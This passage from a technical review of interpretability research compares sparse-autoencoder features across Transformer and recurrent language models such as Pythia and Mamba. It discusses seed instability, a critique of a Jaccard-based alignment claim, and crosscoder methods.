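| Expansion factor 64 | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK instead of L1 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Web text (OpenWebText) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
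| 2.8-billion-parameter models | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

### How much of the mismatch comes from the architecture

In the main experiment, the average similarity for Mamba is 0.319 below a perfect score of 1. Retraining only the SAE accounts for 0.194 of this gap, switching to a second Pythia model adds 0.081, and switching to Mamba adds 0.044. By this rough accounting, the architecture explains about a seventh of the mismatch. Its contribution is between 0.02 and 0.055 in every row of the table, which is good evidence that most of what these SAEs find in Pythia also exists in Mamba.

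The size of the architecture effect is less certain. Changing the evaluation text from the main corpus, SlimPajama, to OpenWebText raised the Mamba average by 0.06, which is more than the effect itself. Wang and colleagues used OpenWebText for the main result in their October 2024 preprint, so the headline numbers differ between the two versions. The result for a new SAE seed on code is identical to the main experiment's to three decimals, so they may not have recomputed it.

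The comparison may also slightly overstate how similar Mamba's features are to Pythia's. Each Pythia feature could be matched to a feature from any of 24 Mamba SAEs, but from only 12 layers of a second Pythia, and a larger pool tends to give a higher maximum. There was also no second set of Mamba SAEs, which could bias the comparison the other way. If Mamba's SAEs vary more between seeds than Pythia's, part of the 0.044 difference comes from that variation.

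Average similarity also depends on the mix of features. When Wang and colleagues matched Mamba's features to Pythia's, the average was 0.74, higher than between two Pythia models. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers dominated by simple features, which are easy to match closely. The direction of matching mattered even more for RWKV-169M, where the average was 0.61 starting from Pythia's features and 0.49 starting from RWKV's. In the preprint, they suggest SAE training as one possible reason for the lower numbers and decline to conclude that RWKV is less similar to a Transformer than Mamba is.

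More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, and most of these respond to a single token or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, with layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24.

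To separate the effect of complexity from that of architecture, Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. The two scores differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of features, and the difference fell between $-0.23$ and $+0.07$ for 90%. GPT-4o rated each feature's complexity, and its ratings agreed only loosely with those of human experts ($R^2 = 0.29$ on 64 features). Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a low score may mean only that two complex features activate more strongly on different examples of the same theme.

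The paper's training recipe is now dated. Its main SAEs use an L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, and their biases start at zero, with no centering. The paper doesn't report L0 or the number of dead features. Mamba now has successors in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and Young has since decomposed the recurrent state itself. The paper's baselines hold up much better than its SAEs, but later comparisons have not always included them.

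### Mamba writes one token late

Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba completes a repeated pattern. Given a text of the form A B … A, a language model should predict B. A Transformer does this with two attention heads. The first copies information about A to the position of B. At the second A, the other head finds that position and retrieves B.

They used path patching to find where Mamba stores the pair. They ran the model on the original text and on a version with B swapped for a different token, then replaced one internal activation with its value from the altered text. They measured how far the logit of B (its score before the softmax) fell, using 128 random examples for each distance between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens.

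1. Replacing the recurrent state just before the second A lowered the logit by 8 to 10 when they did it at layer 17, and by at most 2 at layer 20. Most other layers had little effect.
2. Replacing layer 17's input to the state at the token *after* B lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Replacing it at B itself changed the logit by 0.01 at most.
3. Before it reaches the state, the input passes through Mamba's short convolution, which mixes four neighbouring tokens. Changing what the convolution received from B lowered the logit by 9 to 15. Changing what it received from A lowered it by 8 to 11.

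The convolution therefore combines A and B, and the model writes the pair into the state one token late. Wang and colleagues call this "off-by-one". They saw the same delay in a task about remembering names, but don't know why it arises. Mamba could in principle write B immediately.

Because of the delay, the token at which a recurrent layer writes may not be the token the write is about, which makes it harder to label what the layer stores. The delay could also interfere with matching features between architectures. A feature for a name in Mamba's state would fire one token later than a Transformer's feature for the same name, so a token-by-token correlation would miss the pair. The evidence comes only from Mamba-130M, so it doesn't show whether Gated DeltaNet or RWKV-7 behave the same way.

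### The 2026 comparison with Pythia-70M

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, but its comparison is less well controlled. Nagaraj and colleagues compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their Mamba SAE has 12,288 features (an expansion factor of 16), while the public Pythia SAE has 32,768 (an expansion factor of 64).

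They ignored the strength of each feature and recorded only whether it was above zero. For a Mamba feature that fires on the set of tokens $M$ and a Pythia feature that fires on the set $P$, their measure is the Jaccard similarity

$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

The two features in the earlier example, which fired on the same two tokens with different strengths, would score a perfect 1. Nagaraj and colleagues take each Mamba feature's highest score across all 32,768 Pythia features and call the feature aligned if that score is above 0.35. They count 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) as aligned and conclude that the two models converge on "virtually identical latent geometries".

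The scores don't support that conclusion. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 across features. If two features fire equally often, a Jaccard similarity of 0.41 means that each is active on only 58% of the tokens where the other is. The 0.35 threshold came from the observed range of scores, so "aligned" means only that a feature scored near the top of a low, narrow range. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds merely describe the data, and suggest that future work compare them with random pairs.

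The narrow range of scores is also suspicious. No feature scored above 0.41, and none scored near zero, as a dead or very rare feature usually would. Wang and colleagues found near-perfect partners for a quarter of Pythia's features, many of them single-token features, and the same Mamba model should have such features here.

One possible explanation is that the features aren't sparse. Suppose Pythia's dictionary contains one feature that fires on every token. Its Jaccard similarity with any Mamba feature then equals the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires. If nearly all Mamba features fired on 35% to 41% of tokens, the reported result would follow regardless of what the features represent. Nagaraj and colleagues describe some features that respond only to particular tokens, such as the "External links" headings of Wikipedia articles. But their examples show the strongest activations,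 while the Jaccard similarity counts every value above zero. The paper doesn't report L0 or firing rates, which would show whether the features are sparse.

### Does the difference in width matter?

Nagaraj and colleagues describe two ways the difference in dictionary size could distort the comparison. Pythia's larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more candidate matches, which may raise its best score. Mamba's smaller dictionary may force unrelated concepts to share a feature, which would look like a weakness of the architecture.

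Their reply addresses only feature sharing. One of the three unaligned features, number 4454, fires on slashes in web addresses, on the hyphen in "K-12" and on a capitalized fragment of Spanish. Its closest Pythia feature fires on line breaks after times in tables. They argue that Mamba's mixing of formatting tokens with each other must come from its limited memory, because a dictionary that was merely too small would mix concepts arbitrarily.

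Both explanations, however, predict a structured mixture rather than a random one. The features of a dictionary that is too narrow go mainly to whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. Rare formatting tokens reduce it little, so they are natural candidates to share one feature. The evidence is also limited to a single pair of features, taken from the handful with unusually low scores. The text says that feature 4454 fires on the same table times as its partner, but none of the examples shown for it are table times. Nagaraj and colleagues concede that the argument is qualitative and call for SAEs of matching size.

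The reply also does not address the effect of the larger candidate pool, which is the issue that bears on the 99.98% figure. Two checks would need no new training. One is to draw 12,288 of Pythia's features at random and recompute the best scores. The other is to shift Pythia's activations by a few thousand tokens relative to Mamba's, which keeps every firing rate but destroys any shared meaning. If the scores remained near 0.35 after the shift, the alignment would be an artifact. Sampling random pairs, as Nagaraj and colleagues suggest, would be too lenient a test because the reported scores are maxima over 32,768 candidates.

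Wang and colleagues' results give a little indirect evidence on width. Doubling the dictionary width in both models raised the Mamba average slightly, from 0.681 to 0.701. But this comparison in effect widens only one of the two dictionaries, and nobody appears to have tested that.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Any two dictionaries differ partly because of chance in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

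Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so here one can compare their directions directly. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it separately on the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

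Even with nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature found in a Mamba dictionary but not in a Pythia one could therefore also be a real feature that only one of the dictionaries learned by chance.

The training choices in earlier sections also affect how well SAEs trained from different seeds agree. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with a wider dictionary or a larger $k$ and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Wang and colleagues' table shows the same pattern, with the same-model score falling from 0.806 to 0.726 under TopK. The two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose compare feature directions while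 Wang and colleagues compare feature activity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a reason this may be less worrying than it sounds. They estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they covered low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across seeds.

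Two SAEs can represent the same concept equally well even if none of their individual features closely match. Suppose, for example, that a concept's activations spread evenly in all directions over a plane. One SAE covers the plane with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The second set is the first rotated by 60°, so both fit equally well. But no feature in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would classify all six as unshared. Comparing the planes that the two sets span would show a perfect match.

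Dictionaries trained on recurrent states overlap far less across seeds. Young trained WriteSAE with three seeds and found that under 1% of atoms matched at a cosine above 0.9. Even if that share is out of all 2,048 atoms, most of which are dead, at most 20 atoms matched, or about 6% of the 316 live ones. The threshold is also stricter than Paulo and Belrose's, because the cosine between two rank-1 atoms is the product of their key-side and value-side cosines. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 on each side therefore reach only 0.81.

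The numbers of registers and bundles, Young's two classes of atom, varied by only 4% to 12% between seeds, so one can compare how many atoms of each class two models have, but not the individual atoms. However, Young trained the Mamba-2 SAE for 50 epochs and the Qwen3.5-0.8B SAE for 20, and the published counts use $k = 64$ for Mamba-2 and 32 for Qwen3.5. These settings could account for some of the difference that Young attributes to the models' write rules.

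### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a version that works on pairs of activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$, from the same piece of text:

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B z$$

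Each feature has one value and two decoder directions, one for each model. The relative length of these directions shows which model the feature belongs to:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and 0.5 means that both models use it equally. The usual constraint that every decoder direction has length 1 would have to be dropped, because it would make this ratio 0.5 for every feature.

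Crosscoders are biased towards shared features because a feature that lowers both models' errors reduces the loss more than one that lowers only one model's error. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89. To counter this bias, they reserve part of the dictionary, 5% in the main experiments, for each model alone and fix the other model's decoder weights for those features at zero. On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts unique to one model but also produced more false positives.

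On the real models, the method found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Amplifying either feature changed the answers of the model it came from and barely affected the other model. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding candidates to test.

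The method doesn't remove the dependence on seeds either. Across five runs with different seeds and different sizes of the reserved part, the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower political features in two or three. Wang and colleagues had warned that crosscoders might treat two models' features for the same theme as different if each model responds more strongly to different examples.

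Despite the title, all the models in these experiments are Transformers, and no published crosscoder appears to have been trained on a Transformer together with a Mamba or hybrid model. Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M would be a convenient first pair because they share a tokenizer. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a special procedure to align text between models with different tokenizers. One would have to rescale the two models' activations to match, because otherwise the model with larger activation norms would dominate the sum of squared errors. A crosscoder gives both models the same active features on each token, so it can't show whether Mamba needs more active features than a Transformer.

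### What a sound comparison would hold equal

The dictionaries for both models should use the same sparsity rule, because switching from L1 to TopK changed Wang and colleagues' same-model score by 0.08, almost twice the gap they found between architectures. With an L1 penalty, the dictionaries should have the same L0 rather than the same $\lambda$.

Comparing TopK SAEs at equal $k$ may be unfair to Mamba. If recurrent layers spread their output over more small contributions, an SAE with the same $k$ will explain less variance in Mamba than in a Transformer, and Mamba's features will look worse for that reason alone. Training SAEs on both models at several values of $k$ would allow one comparison at equal $k$ and another at equal variance explained. A difference between the models that appears in only one of these comparisons may be due to how the SAEs were matched.

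When two models have the same activation dimension, dictionaries with equal expansion factors also have equal width. When the dimensions differ, as with Pythia-70M and Mamba-130M, the dictionaries can have equal expansion factors or equal width, but not both. An expansion factor of 16 would give Pythia 8,192 features and Mamba 12,288. Equal width matters more for matching features between dictionaries, because the best match depends on the number of candidates, but results for both settings would be worth reporting.

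Dictionaries of equal width can have different numbers of live features. A dead feature has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with anything is undefined, and the average correlation depends on whether researchers drop the feature or count its correlation as zero. Publishing the number of live features, and sampling the larger live set down to the size of the smaller one, would remove the difference. The problem matters most for recurrent states, where the share of dead features differed widely between Young's SAEs.

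The comparison should use language models trained on the same text, as Pythia and Mamba were, and SAEs trained on the same tokens in passages of the same length. Repeating the evaluation on a second corpus is also worthwhile because the averages differed so much between web text and SlimPajama.

Each model needs at least two SAEs trained with different seeds. With two per model, there are six pairs of dictionaries, of which two are from the same model and four are across architectures. If the cross-architecture pairs agree about as well as the same-model pairs, there is no sign of an architectural difference. If they agree less, a second Pythia trained with a different seed would show how much of the gap also appears between models of the same architecture.
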